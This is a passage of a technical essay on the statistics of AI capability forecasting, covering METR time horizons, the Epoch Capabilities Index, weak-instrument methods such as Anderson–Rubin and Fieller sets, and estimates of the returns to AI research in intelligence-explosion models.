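ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could change the slope but could not test for it. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times understate the length of long tasks relative to short ones, which compresses the time scale. Suppose the people who did 17-hour tasks were twice as fast, relative to a typical professional, as those who did 4-minute tasks. The recorded times would then span eight doublings instead of the true nine, and a true doubling time of 116 days would look like 131. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

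Curvature depends even more on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so its method does not build exponential growth into the results. But if their difficulty curve became half as steep beyond 30 hours, the horizons of steadily improving AI models would start to double twice as often. A robust test would detect this acceleration even though the models were improving no faster than before.

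### A smooth bend or a break?

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration using a method closer to real forecasting than Moss's. It fitted eight curves to the data up to a given date, measured their errors over the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated this. It applied the method to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML, a benchmark in which AI models have five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools.

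On the first three measures, the best specification used separate straight lines for reasoning models and the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line was best. Apart from the short record, Epoch AI's suggested explanation for this difference is that developers have not focused their recent training on working under such tight limits.

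Several smooth accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. In the two-line model, growth continues at a new constant rate after the break, while a quadratic keeps speeding up and a hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date. Six-month forecasts hardly distinguish these models because their predictions are similar in the short run, as are those of two S-curves with very different ceilings.

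Epoch AI identified which curves were close to the best by dropping one observation, or one block of observations, at a time and recording how often each curve came out best. It counted a curve as one of the best if this happened in at least 5% of the trials. The resulting list somewhat resembles a confidence set for the shape of the trend, but its coverage is unknown, and Epoch AI calls the technique approximate. Like Moss, Epoch AI allowed the quadratic to bend only upwards.

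Breaks also raise a testing problem. If growth never changed, a break has no date, so the date is one of those parameters that disappear when another is zero. An analyst who tries many dates and keeps the strongest result also needs a higher cutoff, because each added date makes a strong result more likely by chance. Epoch AI avoided part of this problem by dividing the AI models by type instead of by a date chosen to fit. It acknowledges that the division isn't clean, because developers also expanded reinforcement learning and the computing power used to run AI models at about the same time. The series can show that something changed in 2024 without showing which of these changes was responsible.

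### Acceleration at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR examined whether growth had sped up again. Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR's overall estimate of the speedup, which also draws on the redacted evidence, is about 2 times, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.

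An acceleration factor is a ratio of two slopes, so Fieller's method applies. The denominator, the slope before October 2025, was clearly above zero, so a valid confidence set for the factor will be bounded. It is still unclear whether a change of slope is the right description.

Mowshowitz notes that if only public AI models are included, a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of AI models, could explain the data with no other change in pace. The internal AI models that METR added to the chart rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with other trend lines and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits quite well.

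With so short a record, it is hard to tell a jump from a change in slope. Suppose Anthropic had built seven AI models at two-month intervals between October 2025 and October 2026, and the fourth belonged to a new and larger family. If an analyst allows for a jump at the fourth model, the standard error of the slope doubles, because the split between the first three models and the last four accounts for three quarters of the variation in release date. The distinction matters for forecasts because a steeper slope adds to progress every year, while a jump adds to it only once.

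METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch AI places the previous acceleration, which is associated with reasoning models, partly within that period, so doubling the period's pace probably means more than doubling the pace of 2023.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. A trend alone cannot establish this, since a well-timed increase in computing power would produce the same data points. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR had further reasons for its conclusion, but that Anthropic redacted them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

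### Why the points are not independent

All of these calculations treat each AI model as independent evidence, but neighboring points on a capability chart share much of their error.

METR and Epoch AI usually fit the trend to AI models that outscored all earlier ones when released. This makes the series rise by construction and favors AI models whose scores happened to come out too high. The bias grows with the number of candidates. If the scores of equally capable AI models vary with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the best score will be too high by an average of 0.28 doublings among two models and 0.58 among five. If the industry went from two serious releases per quarter to five, the plotted scores would therefore rise by 0.3 doublings without any real progress. This is small next to annual growth of 2.8 doublings, but it would look like a slight acceleration.

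Epoch AI checked for such effects by preparing the data in four ways, including one that used only the main numbered releases of three companies. Its broad conclusions did not change. Two versions turn the record into a daily series so that a busy release schedule doesn't look like faster progress. A daily series has hundreds of points but no more information than the releases behind it, so ordinary standard errors would be far too small. Epoch AI sensibly removed whole blocks of days when it checked how stable the rankings were.

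METR is also selective about which AI models it measures. It warns that its chart is not a complete record, because it has limited capacity and tends to prioritize evaluations relevant to the risks of AI autonomy. Of the 33 models with old estimates, it re-estimated only 14 on the new suite, and it left out some of the others because they were far from the frontier when released.

Shared tasks create a subtler dependence between the estimates. An AI model's horizon depends mostly on tasks near the limit of its ability, and AI models released at about the same time have similar limits. If the suite's two-hour tasks happen to be easy for their length, the horizons of several consecutive AI models are overestimated, which is hard to distinguish from a bend in the trend. This effect appeared when the suite changed in January 2026. The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell, while those for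 all five of the more recent AI models in METR's comparison rose. At least two thirds of the new suite's tasks had been in the old one, so a complete change of tasks might have tilted the trend line further.

A few tasks can therefore affect several points at once. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Passing one or two more of them would raise a model's horizon significantly. Most were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning problems, and OpenAI had said openly that it trained its Codex models for such work. If several developers train for the same kinds of tasks at the same time, their models will rise above the trend together.

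This also weakens the argument that different benchmarks confirm one another. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains. A critic of the chart replied on Transformer, an AI news site, that annotators had guessed many of the human times for those benchmarks, and that developers train aggressively for all of them. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures likewise come mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so they are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

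AI models from one developer often share a base. On the AECI chart, two internal models each have the same date as a public model and differ from it by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. dprkay takes each pair to be two checkpoints of the same pre-trained model. If the errors of two such points have a correlation of 0.9, together they determine the level of the trend about as well as 1.05 independent points would.

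The seven-model series shows signs of dependence too. GPT-4 lies above the fitted line, the next three AI models lie below it, and the last three lie above it again. Either a real acceleration or lasting shocks would produce this pattern, and seven points are too few to tell which did. If dependence doubled the standard errors, the slope would still be 3.5 standard errors from zero and its confidence set would stay bounded. The curvature would be only 1.2 standard errors from zero, leaving hardly any evidence of acceleration.

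## Using one capability measure to predict another

When METR has no reliable time horizon for an AI model, analysts often estimate one from the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). That score is a noisy estimate, and economists routinely use instrumental variables to deal with noise in a predictor.

### How Epoch AI estimates the index

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, gives the equation behind the index:

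score = *σ*(*α*<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)).

The score is a share between 0 and 1. *C*<sub>m</sub> is the AI model's capability, *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α*<sub>b</sub> is its discrimination. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 1, a score of 88% puts an AI model two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 27% puts it one unit below. Epoch AI fits all three sets of values together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Its data cover about 50 benchmarks and 200 AI models, but most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

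The equation doesn't determine the zero point or the unit of the capability scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Epoch AI sets the zero point and unit by convention, and GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because that convention changed.

The choice of *σ* matters more. With the logistic curve, going from 88% to 95% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 72%. With a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, it takes the same gain as going from 50% to only 57%. Both versions explain between 86% and 87% of the variation, so we can't tell from the scores which is right.

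To convert ECI into a horizon, an analyst regresses the logarithm of the horizon on ECI for the AI models that have both measures, then uses the fitted line to predict the horizons of other models. This works reasonably well because the two measures correlate strongly. But analysts mostly need the conversion for the newest and strongest AI models, which lie beyond most of the points used to fit the line.

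### Noise in the index flattens the line

Let *C* be an AI model's true position on the index and *w* = *C* + *u* its measured position, where *u* is noise. The logarithm of its horizon is *y* = *a* + *bC* + *e*. Least squares estimates the slope as the covariance of *w* and *y* divided by the variance of *w*. If the noise is unrelated to *C* and *e*, the covariance is *b* × var(*C*), but the variance is var(*C*) + var(*u*). In large samples, the estimated slope is therefore

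*b* × var(*C*) / (var(*C*) + var(*u*)).

Noise in the horizons, by contrast, only adds scatter around the line, even when the intervals are as wide as the one Cotra gives for Claude Opus 4.6.

Suppose the noise in the index has a standard deviation of 2 points. If the AI models' true positions have a standard deviation of 10 points, the line is only 4% too flat. If the analyst uses only recent frontier models, whose true positions have a standard deviation of 3 points, the line is 31% too flat.

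Whether this is a problem depends on what the analyst wants to predict. The flatter line gives the best prediction for another AI model from the same population, because an unusually high score is probably partly luck. But it underestimates growth rates. Suppose that each index point really corresponds to 0.2 doublings of the horizon and the index rises by 15 points a year. Horizons then double every 4 months, but an analyst using the flatter line would conclude that they double every 5.8 months. The flatter line also gives horizons that are too short for AI models that score far above the ones used to fit it.

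### A second benchmark as an instrument

Now suppose that the analyst has a second index, *z* = *C* + *u*′, built from different benchmarks. For a proposed slope *b*₀, the implied errors are

*y* − *b*₀*w* = *a* + (*b* − *b*₀)*C* + *e* − *b*₀*u*.

At the true slope, the *C* term cancels, leaving *a* + *e* − *bu*. If the noise in *z* is unrelated to *u* and *e*, so is *z*, and the analyst can use *z* as an instrument in an Anderson–Rubin (AR) test. The corresponding slope estimate is the covariance of *z* with *y* divided by the covariance of *z* with *w*. Both covariances contain var(*C*) but not var(*u*), so the bias disappears.

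Epoch AI could try this by dividing its benchmarks into two groups and computing an index from each. Using one benchmark as an instrument for the full ECI would not work, because that benchmark's noise is also in the ECI.

The bias returns if *u* and *u*′ are correlated, which happens when the two indices contain similar tasks or when the answers to both have leaked into the training data. Among the recent frontier models in the example, the slope would be 18% too flat if half the noise were common to both indices, and 31% too flat if all of it were. In the latter case, the instrument would remove none of the bias, even though it would look very strong.

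Training can bias the slope in the other direction. If developers train for the tasks in *z* and for tasks like METR's, some AI models will do well on both without being equally strong on *w*, which makes the estimated slope too steep. If developers train for all three, the bias could be in either direction.

Lewis suggests that the ECI and METR's horizons already share this kind of distortion. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. METR's suite has a similar shift, from single-step tasks, which make up roughly its easiest quarter, to longer tasks that require many steps to succeed in a row. On the longer tasks, a small gain in reliability per step raises the success rate a lot. AI models that improved steadily would therefore appear to improve faster on both measures as they moved on to the more discriminating tests.

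The explanation also fits Epoch AI's finding of no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark with lower discrimination. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, since newer benchmarks could be more discriminating even if the index measures capability correctly. But if the explanation is right, using one of the two measures as an instrument for the other would not remove the distortion.

### What seven AI models could show

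Training compute might be a better instrument because it shares no questions with any test, but few AI systems have both a compute estimate and a METR horizon. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 systems up to August 2026 and found only seven with both. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate but no horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a horizon but only eight had a compute estimate.

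With seven observations and one instrument, the cutoff for the AR statistic is 6.61. The AR set is bounded only if the correlation between the index and the instrument is above 0.75. The table continues the example with a second index as the instrument. Both indices have noise of 2 points, the horizons scatter by 0.5 doublings, and the true slope is 0.2 doublings per point. For simplicity, the variances and correlations in each sample match these values exactly.

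| Spread of true positions | Correlation of the two indices | Least-squares interval | Wald interval with the instrument | AR set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.96 | 0.12 to 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| 5 points | 0.86 | 0.04 to 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.52 |
| 3 points | 0.69 | −0.05 to 0.33 | −0.09 to 0.49 | every number |

Seven AI models can therefore be enough if they differ widely in capability. With a spread of 5 points, the AR set is bounded but not very useful. An AI model 10 points above average could have a horizon 1.5 to 38 times as long as the average model's, while the Wald interval's upper limit is 12 times. With a spread of 3 points, the data contain too little information to bound the slope.

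Costa's seven systems are also a poor sample for this purpose. They cluster in time, and the ones with more compute probably benefited from newer training methods. If those methods lengthen horizons by more than they raise the index, compute is not a valid instrument. An empty AR set would reveal the problem, but the set can't be empty with only one instrument. Running METR's tasks on some of the 35 open-weight systems would help considerably, since their compute is known.

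### Linking METR's old and new tasks

Costa also examined the conversion between horizons from METR's old and new task suites, which ought to agree closely, using the seven systems that had both. If each system's new horizon were the same multiple of its old one, the slope between their logarithms would be 1. Costa estimated the slope at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. Leaving out any one system gave slopes between 1.126 and 1.275.

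A doubling on the old tasks therefore corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. The old suite's doubling time since 2023 is 165 days, which would convert to 137 days on the new suite, close to the 131 days that METR reports. This agreement is not independent evidence, because both figures come from mostly the same AI models.

Costa points out that least squares treats the old horizons as exact. Noise in them flattens the fitted line, so the true slope may be higher than 1.206. But the suites share most of their tasks, so their errors tend to move together, which offsets some of the flattening.

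Seven AI models give an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Costa calculates that METR would need about 31 models measured on both suites to detect a 10% difference equally reliably, if the noise and the spread of horizons stayed the same. METR had old estimates for 33 models, so it would have had to rerun nearly all of them. Choosing models from across the whole range of horizons could reduce the number needed.

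The estimated slope can also depend on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in raw scores and 1.98 in the logarithm of the score. An analyst could therefore use the same six systems to argue either that the new test only shifts scores or that it doubles the differences between them. Detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 in log-odds would take about 23 systems.

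### Allowing the instrument a direct effect

Few benchmarks are likely to be perfectly valid instruments, so an analyst may prefer the profiled AR test, which allows the instrument to affect the outcome directly, within a chosen range. With one instrument, a direct effect of up to *g* in either direction adds uncertainty of *g*/|*π*| on each side of the estimate, where *π* is the first-stage coefficient. More data would not reduce this added uncertainty.

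*Profiled Anderson–Rubin Test* illustrates this with American retirement saving. The instrument is a worker's eligibility for a 401(k) plan, the treatment is participation in one, and the outcome is the worker's net financial assets. If eligibility has no direct effect on assets, the 95% set runs from $9,620 to $16,820. Each $1,000 of direct effect that the analyst allows widens the set by about $1,430 at each end, and at $6,700 the set reaches zero. The profiled set is almost the same as one built from Wald intervals because the instrument is so strong, with a first-stage F of 12,484.

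The return to schooling is much more sensitive. The table gives the profiled sets for the quarter-of-birth data, with year of birth as the only control. The allowed direct effect is a typical (root-mean-square) effect on wages across all the men.

| Allowed direct effect on wages | Three instruments (F = 32) | Thirty instruments (F = 4.9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% to 15.3% | 1.4% to 17.9% |
| 0.5% | −4.4% to 26.9% | −11.4% to 32.0% |
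| 1% | −15.5% to 38.6% | −25.1% to 46.4% |
| 3% | −63.7% to 87.3% | −85.9% to 107.9% |

A direct effect of 0.5% is plausible, since the family-income differences that Bound and colleagues found have an effect of about 0.4% on this measure. So the robust set of 6.3% to 15.3% depends heavily on assuming that quarter of birth has no direct effect.

The same method would work for converting one benchmark score into another. Suppose each point on the second index could directly change the horizon by up to 0.05 doublings in either direction, because developers train for similar tasks. With seven AI models and a spread of 10 points, the confidence set for the slope would widen from 0.13–0.29 to 0.08–0.36. With a spread of 5 points, it would widen from 0.06–0.52 to between −0.02 and 0.68, so the data would no longer show that a higher index goes with a longer horizon. The ±0.05 range also covers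 some shared noise between the indices, which acts like a negative direct effect.

Whether the set is bounded depends only on the first stage, so allowing a direct effect does not change it. The test is also conservative. If the true direct effect lies well inside the chosen range, the test will almost never reject the true slope in a large sample, so the sets are wider than necessary. The bigger difficulty for AI benchmarks is choosing the range, since nobody has measured how much training for one benchmark lengthens METR's horizons.

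### Converted horizons and work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons converted from ECI with figures for real work at two AI companies. For the same AI models at an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also converted the ECI of the frontier on 1 September 2026 and got 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

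A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years of progress at METR's rate. Sampling error in the conversion is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the analyst had a spread of 10 points and 26 AI models, the number with METR horizons in Costa's audit, the AR set for the slope in the earlier example would be 0.17 to 0.23. For an AI model 10 points above average, the slopes at the two ends of that range give horizons that differ by a factor of only about 1.5. Correcting for noise in the index would also lengthen the converted horizons, which would widen Naam's gap.

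Naam responds to the objections that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Such a lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, but not those of 33 and 41, which compare like with like.

Impossible tasks could greatly lower the measured 80% horizon. The OpenAI data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that take people two to four hours. Suppose this figure and the 12-minute 80% horizon describe the same mix of work. A logistic curve through both points has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. If 15% of the tasks were impossible at any length, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 50 minutes instead of 12, and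 Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to 8. The 50% horizon would rise only to about three and a half hours, so it would make a fairer comparison.

The type of task matters too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained AI models). If those tasks were equally long, the difference in success would correspond to about six doublings of task length on the same curve, which is more than the gap between the converted and internal horizons.

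These figures suggest that the main problem is a difference in tasks rather than weak identification. The conversion estimates how an AI model would do on METR's self-contained, automatically checkable tasks, while OpenAI's figure measures how agents do on the work its researchers give them. An AR set for the conversion could be narrow and correct for METR's tasks and still miss the internal horizon by a factor of 30, an error that can be found only by measuring performance on the real work.

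Naam's evidence on growth is weaker than the evidence on levels. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. At METR's rate, the horizon should have doubled about once in those four months, which would raise the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks by only about ten percentage points. A modest shift towards harder tasks could hide that gain. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the mix of tasks probably changes as the agents improve.

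OpenAI also announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 12-minute horizon at 80% success, because an agent can complete some long tasks and still fail more than a fifth of short ones, especially if the short ones are badly specified.

### Do equal steps on a scale mean equal progress?

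Lewis objects more fundamentally that no measure of AI capability has meaningful intervals. Someone who scores six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores four, but not 50% better. The size of a step on the ECI depends on the assumption that every benchmark has the same logistic shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. If each benchmark could have its own shape, even unlimited data would determine only the order of the AI models. The intervals would then be unidentified rather than weakly identified, and an AR set that assumed the logistic shape could not show this.

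Time horizons do have a natural unit, but Lewis doubts that they are proportional to capability. If they were, the 426-minute gain from Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis proposes that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons. On this view, the ECI's linear growth and the horizons' exponential growth show the same progress in different units.

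The objection is strongest against claims about acceleration, because stretching one part of a scale can by itself make a trend curve. The agreement between ECI and horizons is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems if both scales are stretched at the same point.

Dated forecasts are less exposed to this problem because they don't need intervals on the scale to measure "true" capability. If the logarithm of the horizon has risen steadily for years, a forecaster can extend the trend for that reason alone, and the choice of scale doesn't affect whether an AI model can complete a month-long task. A commenter on Lewis's post made a similar point about temperature, where the scale is also partly conventional and engineers judge a measure by whether it predicts the outcomes they need. The forecaster still has to assume that growth on the chosen scale will stay regular beyond the data.

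Lewis considers economic measures such as revenue and unemployment the least bad alternative, because people care about them directly. But these measures lag behind capabilities and also depend on competition, prices and how quickly firms learn to use AI.

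## Estimating the returns to AI research from company and industry data

Some forecasters model what would happen if AI systems took over AI research, rather than extending a capability trend. They ask whether progress would then become self-reinforcing or fade out. The answer depends on how much software progress extra research effort produces and how readily labour can replace computing power in research. Economists estimate both parameters from headcounts, wages, prices and growth rates, so this part of AI forecasting is the closest to the textbook problem of weak instruments.

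### Two equations and their thresholds

The idea-production equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>−β</sup>*I*<sup>λ</sup>.

Here *A* is software efficiency, so doubling *A* halves the compute needed for the same result. *I* is research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as *A* rises, and *θ* sets the overall pace. The returns to research are the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*. Under steady growth, efficiency doubles *r* times for each doubling of effort.

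If AI systems do all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. *I* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

That argument leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. To include it, economists replace *I* with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

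*F*(*K*, *L*) = [*γK*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − *γ*)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>.

*K* is research compute, *L* is labour (human or AI), and *γ* is the weight on compute. The elasticity *σ* measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimizing company raises its ratio of compute to labour by *σ*%.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions under which progress explodes when AI labour multiplies but the stock of compute stays fixed. If *σ* is above 1, the threshold is still *r* = 1. If *σ* is 1, the condition becomes (1 − *γ*)*r* > 1. If *σ* is below 1, progress explodes only if *β* is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers could then set off an explosion unaided, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly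 implausible.

The threshold at *σ* = 1 is sharp only in the limit. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour multiplies but compute stays fixed, if the two start with equal weight.

| *σ* | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

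The second row matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which puts the cap at about 30. With *σ* at 0.95, the cap would be over 500,000, too high to be much of a bottleneck. The cap also depends on *γ*. If compute has a weight of two thirds, the cap at *σ* = 0.83 falls from 32 to about 8.

### What each method of estimating *r* assumes

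*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares four ways of estimating the first equation. The simplest divides the growth rate of *A* by the growth rate of *I*. This needs only two numbers, but it assumes that both series have settled into steady exponential growth, or that inputs rise steadily and *λ* is large. Linear regression on an approximate version of the equation needs frequent data and an *A* that never falls. Maximum likelihood avoids the approximation, but the analyst has to specify how random shocks enter, and this choice substantially affects the estimates. Bayesian methods can produce an answer from almost no data by relying on a prior for the remaining information.

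Steady growth justifies the simple ratio, but if *A* and *I* both grow exponentially, their logarithms are perfectly correlated, so the data determine *r* but not *λ* and *β* separately. In data on US productivity and researchers from 1948 to 2014, the correlation is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this reduces about 67 annual observations to an effective sample of about three for estimating the two exponents separately.

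They estimate *β* at 5.42 (standard error 2.51) and *λ* at 1.33 (standard error 0.82). The ratio *λ*/*β* is 0.245, but its bootstrap standard error is 17.4 because some resampled values of *β* are close to zero. In theory, the standard error is infinite. The bootstrap standard error drops to 0.056 when they keep only the resamples with a positive *λ*.

A Fieller set handles this better than either standard error. The smaller standard error implies a correlation of about 0.95 between the two estimates. If the estimates have that correlation and are roughly normal, the 95% set for *r* runs from −0.46 to 0.34. The set is only just bounded, because *β* is 2.2 standard errors from zero, but it clearly excludes 1. The standard error of 17.4 therefore makes the data look uninformative about *r*, when they are enough to place it below the threshold of 1. This conclusion holds only if the number of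 researchers is the right input, and Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that it has no effect on productivity.

For the chess program Stockfish, by contrast, *r* is strongly identified. Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of its efficiency and measured effort by the number of batches of test games run per day. Both exponents are several standard errors from zero, and the estimate of *r* is 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15. The Wald interval (0.53 to 1.12) and the Fieller set (0.54 to 1.15) nearly coincide, but both include 1, so *r* could be above or below 1. Dividing the growth rates would have given an estimate of 2.4, well above 1.

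### Newer estimates for AI software

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress and measured inputs by counting authors on relevant papers. One average rate cannot determine the equation's three parameters, so the results depend a good deal on the prior, which had a median *r* of exactly 1.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended this approach to language models. Their central estimates of the returns to research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models excludes 1.

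Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* using one company's inputs. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. With two thirds of the weight on compute, research inputs grew at about 1.15, against 1.1 for software efficiency, so *r* is about 0.96. If compute stays fixed and *σ* is 1, only labour, which has a third of the weight, can grow. The relevant figure is then a third of *r*, which puts all of their central estimates below 1.

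In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average the exponents from the three central estimates to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, and assume no other bottleneck. Under these assumptions, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times faster within about a year and a half.

That timing depends on *λ* − *β*, which the data barely determine even when they determine the ratio. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' 90% interval for *β* was 0.22 to 4.05. If *r* is held at Chan and colleagues' value of 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes more than five years when *β* is 0.25 and about six months when *β* is 4. A forecaster who knew *r* exactly would therefore know whether progress accelerates, but not how soon anyone would notice.

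Chan and colleagues add that software and compute grew together in the historical data, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from compute. That would make the estimate of *r* too high for a world in which compute is fixed.

The estimate depends just as much on how output is measured. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the returns at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year. But their survey of the evidence lists estimates of efficiency growth ranging from a factor of 1.5 a year for small training runs to a factor of 10 a year for all software improvements together. If inputs triple each year, those figures imply returns (*r*) of 0.4 and 2.1.

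They then ask how much research productivity must rise, per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. If *r* is 1, it must rise by 15%. The observed rise is about 9%, based on Anthropic staff's own estimate of a fourfold speed-up over 16 index points, which is probably too high. However, the threshold is inversely proportional to *r*, and would be 8% if *r* were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Whether the observed rise meets the threshold therefore depends on which plausible value of *r* is used.

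The growth-rate ratio is also reliable only if growth is steady, and that steady growth may have ended. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, and METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

### Four companies and two opposite answers

Without an estimate of *σ* for AI research, a forecaster might use one from the rest of the economy. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labour in the United States, but cautions that it describes traditional capital. In the earlier table's terms, that range would cap the gain from unlimited AI labour at two to five times.

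Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* directly, using OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each one company in one year (the years they list add up to 25). Cost minimization gives the equation

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + *σ* ln(*w*/*p*),

where *H* is the number of employees, *w* is their wage and *p* is the price of compute. The regression slope is the elasticity.

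A second specification assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI models. It replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to *K*/*T*, where *T* is the compute used for training. The equation becomes

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + *σ* ln(*w*/*p*) + (1 − *σ*) ln *T*.

| Estimates of *σ* (standard errors) | Compute as the input | Experiments as the input |
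|---|---|---|
| Main results | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as the instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Labour replaces compute easily in the first specification but hardly at all in the second. Whitfill and Wu describe the results within each column as qualitatively similar, but changing how one variable is calculated was enough to move one column's estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold.

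The second column has a deeper problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute. They set it to one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *T* therefore appears on both sides of the second equation. Collecting the *T* terms on one side turns the equation into a regression of headcount on relative prices and training compute. An estimate near zero means that headcount hardly varied with relative prices after controlling for training compute, and gives no separate information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed over time.

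The ratio of experiment compute to training compute may well have changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. The regression's constant would absorb an error of this kind only if the error stayed the same over time.

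The right specification depends on how research works. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so if experiments can stay the same size, both inputs grow with *A* and the bottleneck loosens even when *σ* is below 1. If experiments must keep pace with the frontier, better software makes the frontier runs larger too, and the number of experiments a company can run doesn't change. Josephson, of the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate, which supports the second view. However, scaling laws show that researchers can already extrapolate some results from small runs.

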